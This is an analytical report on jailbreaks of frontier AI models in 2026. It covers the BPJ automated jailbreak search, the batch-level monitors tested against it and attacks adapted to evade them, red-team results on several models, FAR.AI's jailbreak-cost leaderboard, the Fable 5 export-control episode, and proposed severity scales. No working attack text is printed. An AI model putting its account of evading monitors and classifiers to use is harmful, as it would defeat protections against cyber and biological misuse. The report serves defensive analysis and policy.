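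Monitors that look for similarity can mistake harmless repetition for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical but innocent. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a company that tests its own product by sending the same question in a thousand slightly different forms. A more sensitive monitor catches more attacks but also flags more of this harmless repetition. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analysed this trade-off for the earlier image systems.

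### Tests of batch-level monitoring

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues published a direct test of the institute's advice. Three of its authors work at the institute, including Davies, who led the BPJ paper, so the test was not independent. But the results were mixed, and these three had little reason to make their own recommendation look bad.

They built a monitor that received a stream of requests, with no information about who had sent them, and grouped those with similar content. Once a group had five requests, a second AI model read a sample and judged whether the requests together amounted to an attack. If the model decided they did, the monitor blocked the whole group and any later request that fell into it.

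The researchers ran BPJ on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 250,000 queries for each. It succeeded on 77% of them against a classifier that checked requests one at a time, but on none against the monitor, which flagged its requests as a group within a few queries every time. The monitor also cut another automated attack's success rate from 80% to 9%. But when the researchers adapted the attacks to this kind of monitor, they succeeded up to 100% of the time.

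The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the single-request classifier. The heavy user from the worked example would have 350 of 10,000 requests blocked, which few customers would tolerate. The researchers left lowering this rate to later work. A company could send suspicious groups for review instead of blocking them.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. The experiment's monitors were general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas a company would probably train a classifier for the job. A company could also use account records and payment details, and ban people, none of which the experiment included. But it would have to monitor an enormous amount of traffic. The results show that an attack designed for single-request classifiers can fail completely against a monitor its designer did not plan for. Anyone capable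 of building BPJ would presumably plan for such a monitor next time, so monitoring may help most against people using somebody else's tool.

Two other studies tested the same principle on different kinds of misuse. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) mixed simulated hacking attempts into much more harmless traffic. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a monitor that linked related conversations caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor. It also caught attacks earlier. To limit computation, it ran its most demanding check on only a small part of the traffic, much as Anthropic's two-stage classifier does. The study concluded that such monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve" this misuse, which seems right for a gain of about 11 percentage points.

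The gain was larger when the monitor could match each session to a user. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had experts list the components of a harmful project, such as the fake login page and the email needed to steal someone's password. An AI model then checked which components each session had produced, and the monitor kept a running list for each user. In tests on 336 scenarios, it caught 75% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when a model judged each session alone.

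The improvement reduced accuracy only slightly. Based on the published scores, about 95% of the monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 96% for the session-by-session method. But attacks made up a large part of the test. They are rare in real traffic, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false. The method also works only for projects that experts have described in advance, and Isak and Dressman left for future research the problem of linking several accounts.

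### What the companies did after BPJ

Little is publicly known about the measures the two companies developed against BPJ. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that BPJ was still the strongest jailbreak against the company's deployed classifier. When BPJ was used, the classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model.

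The result suggests that the changes Anthropic had made by then had not fixed the classifier. But the test covered only the classifier, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have noticed and banned an outsider running the search. If the company could stop BPJ in practice, it was probably doing so by other means, such as watching accounts.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which is close to what the institute had recommended. The company's description of its account enforcement doesn't include the number of attackers caught or legitimate users wrongly restricted.

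OpenAI also tried to find universal jailbreaks before anyone else did. It ran several kinds of automated search against GPT-5.6 and its safeguards, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured as hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip for running AI models. That equals about 29 days on 1,000 of those chips. A defender has large advantages in such a search because it can't be banned from its own system and can see information that outsiders can't.

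OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks at first, and 0% after OpenAI made further changes.

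The 10.0% figure is the share of tasks finished, and a safeguard has many chances to interrupt a long task. If it had an independent 1% chance of catching each step, an attacker would get through 200 steps only about 13% of the time. An attacker who rarely finishes long tasks could therefore still succeed much more often on single questions, which matter more for someone seeking advice about a biological weapon.

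The fall to 0% applies to one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about, and does not measure how hard the next would be to find. OpenAI expected any model to have some universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep running its automated searches after release. It had good reason to, since the institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards, often within hours.

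## Tests of newer models from April 2026 on

The institute's BPJ results were about biology, but its best-known safeguard tests in the following months were about hacking. Models had become good enough at attacking computer networks that both companies had extended their classifiers to cover it. The tests also added a harder goal for the attacker than getting a model to answer one question about hacking, which was to keep the model working as an agent through a long attack that the safeguards could interrupt at any step.

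### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it, according to OpenAI's system card. The jailbreak made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden material for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent.

A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have been very useful to an attacker. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's expert-level security tasks, about the same as Claude Mythos Preview's 68.6%. In two of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this was easier than attacking a well-run company. But GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT, while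 Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a small group.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute could not check whether the final set-up worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI had some other evidence that the updates helped. It had hired outside red-teamers to attack its safeguards against hacking, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they found that OpenAI had verified. In biology, experts could still get past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI's monitor caught the jailbreaks that mattered most. These results show only that OpenAI could block attacks it had already seen.

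It is hard to tell from the six hours whether safeguards were getting weaker. In late 2025, the institute's experts needed five to seven hours to jailbreak the best-defended systems on biology, and about ten minutes to jailbreak one of those systems on other kinds of harm. Six hours for hacking is close to the best of those results and may be a large improvement on earlier hacking safeguards. But the models and requests were different, and the testers had more practice. The institute again found universal jailbreaks for hacking in OpenAI's next family of models, GPT-5.6, often within hours, which did not settle the question.

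### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic gave the institute the final version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards before releasing the model on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes the institute's summary of its findings. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

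*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarized this as a jailbreak built within hours and extended to agents within days. The summary is accurate but omits that the extended version worked only sometimes. When Anthropic announced the end of Fable 5's suspension on 30 June, it wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

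The two statements are compatible. The institute did not call its jailbreak universal in the summary, and Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak in the system card as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Its test tasks included exploiting known flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. A jailbreak that could not reliably finish long tasks would probably not meet that definition.

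However, the definition was stricter than the one used for BPJ in February. BPJ counted as universal because it drew out detailed answers to many separate questions, and it did not have to get a model through a long project. The institute's jailbreak for Fable 5 also got answers to separate questions, in more than one area of hacking. If it worked on most such questions, it might well have counted as universal under the February standard, but the institute did not publish the share it worked on, so this is a guess.

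Anthropic also said on 30 June that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were "minor", its term for those that get little further than the safety margin. This is harder to reconcile with the institute's result, because the institute had obtained answers about exploiting software flaws, which are much closer to what the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic may have judged those answers to be fairly harmless, or it may have been thinking only of public claims. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced one such jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

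### How Fable 5 did against other attackers

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. They roughly met that expectation for complete hacking tasks, but lasted a few hours for single questions. The institute warned against using these durations to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

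A better comparison comes from Anthropic's own automated red-teamer, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that would help with anything. Anthropic had it try to get different models to complete the same short hacking tasks:

| Model under attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 with its usual safeguards | 73% |
| Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards | 57% |
| Fable 5 with its safeguards | 5% |

Because the attacker and tasks stayed the same, most of this drop should be due to the safeguards. The drop is probably the clearest sign that Anthropic's defences against hacking became stronger in 2026. However, the test may overstate Fable 5's resistance to attack, because Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers, and a defence should do well against the kind of attacker it was trained on.

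Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a public bounty for jailbreaks of Opus 4.8, using safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

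Participants in the bounty could reach the models only through Gray Swan's platform. They had no API access, so they could not use a program to send requests directly, and Anthropic acknowledged that this ruled out highly automated attacks. The bounty therefore did not test how well the safeguards would work against an attack like BPJ.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test the safeguards, tried BPJ for about five days and found no universal jailbreak. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress with agents. This is mildly encouraging for Anthropic, but a researcher at a leading company had needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, so Trajectory Labs might have failed because it ran out of time or because the safeguards were strong.

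The result is consistent with Anthropic's own test in May, when BPJ still beat the company's deployed classifier on biology. The subjects and classifiers were different, so BPJ could have remained effective in biology while being much harder to use for hacking.

Another partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. The institute's experts, by contrast, had developed their own attack and got answers to single questions within hours. Someone who relied on jailbreaks found online would have had much less success with Fable 5 than a skilled attacker, which is the result Anthropic had been aiming for since 2025.

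### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The companies had arranged all of these tests, which used different tasks and different testers. On 29 July, FAR.AI, the research organisation that had also tested GPT-5, published a comparison that used the same attacks under the same conditions on four companies' models: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI prepared about 1,500 attacks, mostly based on public jailbreaks, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. It then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these subjects. FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker with the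 same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for hacking, $58 for an attack that worked in every subject |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models, some using material that could be found with about fifteen minutes of searching. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argued that every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type that other companies could already defend against. If so, the gap had more to do with how much the companies had invested than with technical limits. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 also do little to stop an attacker who can get similar help from Grok.

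The $14,000 figure needs some care because FAR.AI had no successful attack on those models to base it on. A test in which every attack fails can show only that success is rare. Suppose that all 1,500 attacks failed, and that they were a random sample of the attacks the tools could produce. If a share p of such attacks would work, the chance of 1,500 failures is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%, so it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than one in 500 would work. The attacks were not all random, since an expert at FAR.AI had picked some that seemed promising. More importantly, the calculation applies only to the kinds of attack FAR.AI tried.

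Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The headline prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI also held some attacks back. It thought that a skilled person who learned from each result could find many more jailbreaks. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Why the prices don't compare with BPJ's

FAR.AI's figures may not be directly comparable with the $330 that the institute paid for its search against Anthropic's classifiers. The $14,000 is about 42 times as much, and the $330 is close to the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These comparisons don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's safeguards became 42 times harder to break between November 2025 and July 2026, or that in 2025 they were about as weak as Google's.

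Neither conclusion follows, mainly because the attacks were so different. FAR.AI measured how well each model withstood a prepared set of attacks, whereas BPJ was a search that adapted its attacks to the system it was targeting. Even if a classifier stopped all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, BPJ could still break it for a few hundred dollars. Sonnet 4.5's classifiers might have done very well on FAR.AI's test had it existed in 2025.

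The conditions differed too. The institute's search covered only biology, used accounts exempt from bans and relied on a human-made jailbreak to get past refusals. The institute also scored answers by how detailed they were, whereas FAR.AI counted how many requests an attack worked on. Neither price includes the cost of building the tools.

FAR.AI designed its prices for comparing the four models with each other, and they are useful for that. They apply only to the versions tested, so the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not evidence about later Gemini models, which may have better or worse safeguards.

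### Models released from July to September

Anthropic released two more models that summer with hacking safeguards based on Fable 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 came out on 24 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Three outside companies tested the safeguards on both:

| Tester | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours; completed one task; no new universal jailbreak | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests; no universal jailbreak |
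| 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker; completed no task | Over 6,700 prompts; got nothing it could use in an attack |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 150 attempts per task; completed no task | Useful answers to 2 of 200 questions, neither clearly harmful |

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that the successful approaches were task-specific and took a lot of manual work. In Anthropic's automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5.

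There is no sign in these results that the safeguards became weaker as the models improved, even though Anthropic blocked less ordinary security work than it had with Fable 5. Both newer models could help any user look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 had refused to do.

But the table has no results from the institute. Neither system card reports that the institute tested the hacking safeguards, although it had tested how well Opus 5 could hack. Its experts had got further with Fable 5 in a few hours than the bounty's participants had in about 1,000 hours, so results without them probably overstate how well the safeguards would hold up against the best attackers.

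Anthropic's wording also changed. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. By July it was saying that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Opus 5 or Fable 5, and in September it said the same of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and a large help to the attacker, so a universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not qualify. The later statement is weaker and could still be true if the institute had eventually completed its attack on Fable 5, though the change in wording does not mean that it had.

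A jailbreak of OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could do more harm than one of its earlier models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in September that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for hacking. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

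OpenAI had put more work into the model's own refusals, which had long been the weakest layer. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's account of its release preparations. Astra can also become stricter with users whom OpenAI has flagged as possibly high-risk, according to the model's system card.

This is a large improvement for one model generation, but attackers rarely stop after one failure. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives over 99%. An attacker would still have to get past the classifiers and OpenAI's account monitoring. OpenAI also checked that Astra resisted the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks against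 it, but the 91.5% figure comes from OpenAI's own test.

### Whether BPJ made jailbreaks easier to find

CNAS argued that BPJ had "ushered in a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". It cited the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and quick progress against Fable 5, both within four months of BPJ's publication.

This shows only that the later jailbreaks came after BPJ. OpenAI's system card attributes the GPT-5.5 jailbreak to "expert red-teaming" and does not mention BPJ. In its summary for Anthropic, the institute said it had used manual and automated methods on Fable 5, along with probing by security experts, but it did not name the methods. The institute probably tried BPJ, its best automated attack, on these models. The attack may not have worked, though, and the institute's staff were already very good at finding jailbreaks by hand.

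CNAS also chose a poor baseline for measuring change. It compared the later tests with a result Anthropic reported in January 2026, when red-teamers in a bounty had found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. Those red-teamers were attacking a different system from the ones the institute tested later, and experts outside the bounty had already broken a closely related version. Much of the apparent drop from 1,700 hours without success to success in six hours could come from replacing the bounty's participants with the institute's experts.

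The institute's own earlier results are a better baseline. The six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 were within the range the institute had reported the previous December, so its record does not show jailbreaks becoming easier.

CNAS wrote that companies facing such powerful attacks often have to block harmless requests too, and gave Fable 5's cautious filters as an example. But the underlying model's hacking ability would have been a reason for caution even without BPJ.

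The best argument for CNAS's view is the May test in which BPJ was the strongest known jailbreak against Anthropic's deployed classifier. BPJ clearly made some jailbreaks easier to produce for someone who already had a working copy of it. The Trajectory Labs result is evidence against CNAS's view. To show that BPJ was responsible for the faster results, the institute would have to publish which methods worked on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, and preferably how long its experts took on the same safeguards without BPJ.

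## How governments and companies began to rate jailbreaks

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI expected any model to have some jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote that making a model impossible to jailbreak was probably out of reach. Knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore not very informative. It matters much more what the jailbreak lets people do and how many people can get it.

Companies need to know how serious a jailbreak is to decide which of many reported jailbreaks to fix first, and governments need to know to decide whether to step in. In June 2026 the US government made that decision in about a day, with no agreed way of judging how serious a jailbreak was.

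### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

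Amazon's researchers, not the institute, had found the bypass. It concerned software flaws and was unrelated to the biology questions used to test BPJ. The institute had its own jailbreak for Fable 5 by then, but the government acted because of Amazon's report.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

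The Commerce Department's order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. As Kahn (2026) explained in Fortune, US export law treats giving controlled technology to a non-citizen as an export wherever that person is, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to CNAS, no government had used export-control powers to restrict an AI model before.

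On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

The word "approve" was striking because Anthropic had released the model three weeks earlier without needing approval. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official said any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration.

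### Three views of the same report

The government believed that Amazon had accessed Mythos capabilities that threatened national security. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose this threat because none had reached Mythos's level. The government was also unhappy with how Anthropic had reacted. A source familiar with its thinking said that the company should have fixed the bypass or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated, and that none of this would have happened if it had.

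Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how one of the flaws could be exploited. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. In Anthropic's view, the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

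The comparison is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, although Anthropic ran it itself. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, because a technique that unlocks one borderline task may or may not unlock worse ones, and the only way to find out is to test it on them.

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had worked on security at Microsoft and advised the government. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". The bypass was easy, and an attacker could use it to look for flaws. But according to Kahn, Moussouris thought defenders needed the same help so badly that the benefit outweighed the risk. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

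Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. This was about half right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Moussouris's review did not settle the argument with the White House, partly because Anthropic had chosen the reviewer. Kahn cites an Axios report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a partisan Democrat, and that Anthropic's choice may have made relations worse. A reviewer whom both sides had accepted in advance would have been more useful, whatever the conclusion.

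The American testing centre CAISI later examined the safeguards from before and after the fix. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards were that strong, the technical case for shutting the model down looks weak. However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, which Anthropic published on the day the dispute ended.

### Anthropic's severity scale

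When it announced the end of the controls, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. In early July it published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it described as an early version open to criticism. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for a jailbreak that adds no danger to CJS-4 for a critical one.

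A rater scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work. The score falls if only some of the output is any good and the attacker needs expertise to tell which.
- **Breadth** is how many different hacking tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
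- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. One that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has kept secret, gets 0.

The rater then adds the scores. Writing them as G, B, W and D, in the same order:

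provisional level = band(G + B + W + D), if G > 0

provisional level = CJS-0, if G = 0

Here "band" means looking up which level the total falls into. Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, and its example of a CJS-0 is a database attack taken from common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

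Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which partly justifies adding the scores. Adding the logarithms of quantities is the same as multiplying the quantities (log a + log b = log ab), and the danger of a jailbreak is roughly a product. A jailbreak that helps each attacker twice as much and reaches twice as many attackers is about four times as dangerous. But in a sum of logarithms, a score of 0 multiplies the danger by one instead of reducing it to zero, so the scale needs its separate rule for jailbreaks that give no capability gain.

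The final level can be higher than the provisional one but never lower. A rater might raise it because the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous result, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known ones, or because the company cannot fix it soon.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool could. The same finding today would give the attacker nothing and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

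Because other AI models count as available tools, a company's jailbreaks get a lower severity rating whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. The rating still accurately measures how much one more jailbreak adds to the danger, but it is a poor measure of how well the company's safeguards work.

The rule also favours Anthropic's side of the argument it had just had with the government. If the company was right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass would score 0 for capability gain and rate CJS-0, however easy it was to use. The government would presumably have disputed that score, but the two sides could have tested the company's claim by giving other models the same tasks.

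### The CNAS criteria and process

CNAS published its own proposal, also with four criteria, on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one subject, or several subjects. Depth is whether it works for one question, a longer conversation, or an agent on a long task. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting material is, from material people can already get to material that enables severe harms otherwise out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

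The two schemes overlap a good deal:

| What a rater wants to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within and across subjects |
| Can it last through a long task? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much work is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
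| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| What is the result? | A level from 0 to 4 | A judgement, with no formula |

Depth is a useful addition in the CNAS criteria. The institute's jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer single questions within hours but could not reliably get it through a long attack. That difference would be obvious on the CNAS criteria, while a rater using Anthropic's draft would have to fit it in under capability gain or ease of weaponisation. But the CNAS criteria have no obvious place for a jailbreak that is public but takes great skill to turn into an attack.

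CNAS was more concerned with who would do the rating. It wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, to run a permanent process for new jailbreaks. They would take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try the attack on other companies' models. They would then rate it, share the information across government, and decide what could safely be made public. They would also meet the developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

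Trying the attack on other models would have tested Anthropic's main claim in June before the government acted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies tend to dispute the seriousness of reported jailbreaks, and a government rater would also help with that. But officials have interests too. The US government was a party to the dispute over Fable 5, and under the CNAS plan its own agencies would have rated the jailbreak. Their power over publication would also matter for research like BPJ, which the institute published on its own judgement.

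The response would depend on the rating. CNAS listed options that included patching the jailbreak, restricting the model to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access. The government could also leave the model alone and help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June it had gone almost directly to the most drastic option. Anthropic's plan was less detailed. The company promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple power grids, and to staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

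### Rating the February finding

BPJ is hard to rate under both schemes, especially CJS. Anthropic wrote CJS for hacking, but the institute tested BPJ on biology, so any CJS rating of BPJ has to treat biological tasks as analogous to hacking tasks.

A rater would also have to decide whether to rate the finished jailbreaks, which take little skill to use, or the method for making them, which takes experts weeks or months to rebuild. The table gives the ratings that the published facts support.

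| Criterion | Rating | What the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (CJS) | Probably above 0 | How the answers compare with what a person could get elsewhere |
| Breadth (CJS) | High within biology | Whether the same jailbreaks work on other subjects |
| Ease of weaponisation (CJS) | Fairly high for a finished jailbreak, low for the method | How much easier the practical work would become |
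| Discoverability (CJS) | 0 for the finished jailbreaks, close to 0 for the method | Whether any attacker has rebuilt it |
| Universality (CNAS) | Many prompts in one subject | Whether it extends to several subjects |
| Depth (CNAS) | At least a conversation with follow-up questions, on Anthropic's system | Whether it works for agents on long tasks |
| Unlocks (CNAS) | Detailed answers about biological misuse | Whether those answers were otherwise out of reach |
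| Diffusion (CNAS) | Low; the general idea is public but the attack text is not | How many groups could rebuild it |

Capability gain and "unlocks" are the most important criteria and the hardest to assess. The institute's rubric scores don't show how many details in the answers a person could have found in a library or obtained from a less protected model.

In one of Anthropic's own trials, a model without safeguards helped people write better plans, but in the other, a jailbroken model helped no more than internet search. Neither trial used BPJ. A score above 0 seems likely, but anything more precise would be a guess.

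Ease of weaponisation works less well as a criterion for biology than for hacking. A jailbroken model can sometimes carry out a computer attack itself, so turning the technique into an attack may take little further work. Someone seeking a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, even if the model answers readily. A version of CJS for biology would need a criterion that covers these steps.

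Nobody can calculate BPJ's total score without a score for capability gain, but its very low score for discoverability would probably keep the provisional level below critical. A rater could then raise that level, and for a method like BPJ this discretion could matter more than the total score. BPJ fits one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level almost exactly. The institute had said that no single patch would remove the weakness, and three months later BPJ still beat Anthropic's deployed classifier.

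The rating would also have changed over time. On the CNAS criteria, BPJ started at the bottom of the diffusion scale, when only a single sophisticated team had it, and moved up when the institute published its paper. BPJ would jump again if someone released working code, even though the attack would be the same.

### What has happened to the two schemes

Anthropic has started to use terms from its severity scale. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out one rated CJS-3. A jailbreak that fully unlocked Fable 5.1 could give an attacker at least as much help with hacking as one that fully unlocked Fable 5, because Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 in Anthropic's internal tests of hacking ability.

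In November, the wider industry was still proposing ways to rate jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's. The Forum's proposal gives the idea broader backing than one company's draft, but it does not show that companies are rating jailbreaks the same way.

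Another option is the score from 0 to 10 described in *Jailbreak Evaluation* and used by 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws. The score depends partly on how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, a criterion missing from CJS and the CNAS proposal. Each of BPJ's finished jailbreaks would score low on that criterion because the institute made it for one company's system, though the method itself would score higher.

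The Forum's proposal, like Anthropic's, resembles CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looked for lessons in CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams found a severity score useful but insufficient for deciding what to fix first. CJS conveniently combines severity and likelihood in one number, but a rare, severe jailbreak can get the same score as a common, moderate one.

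Parts of the CNAS process resemble promises that Anthropic made to the US government on 30 June. The company said it would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share its new safeguards so that the government could test them. It also offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic's commitments are voluntary, and they do not oblige the government to reproduce or rate a jailbreak before acting on it. Anthropic wanted binding rules that applied equally to all leading developers.

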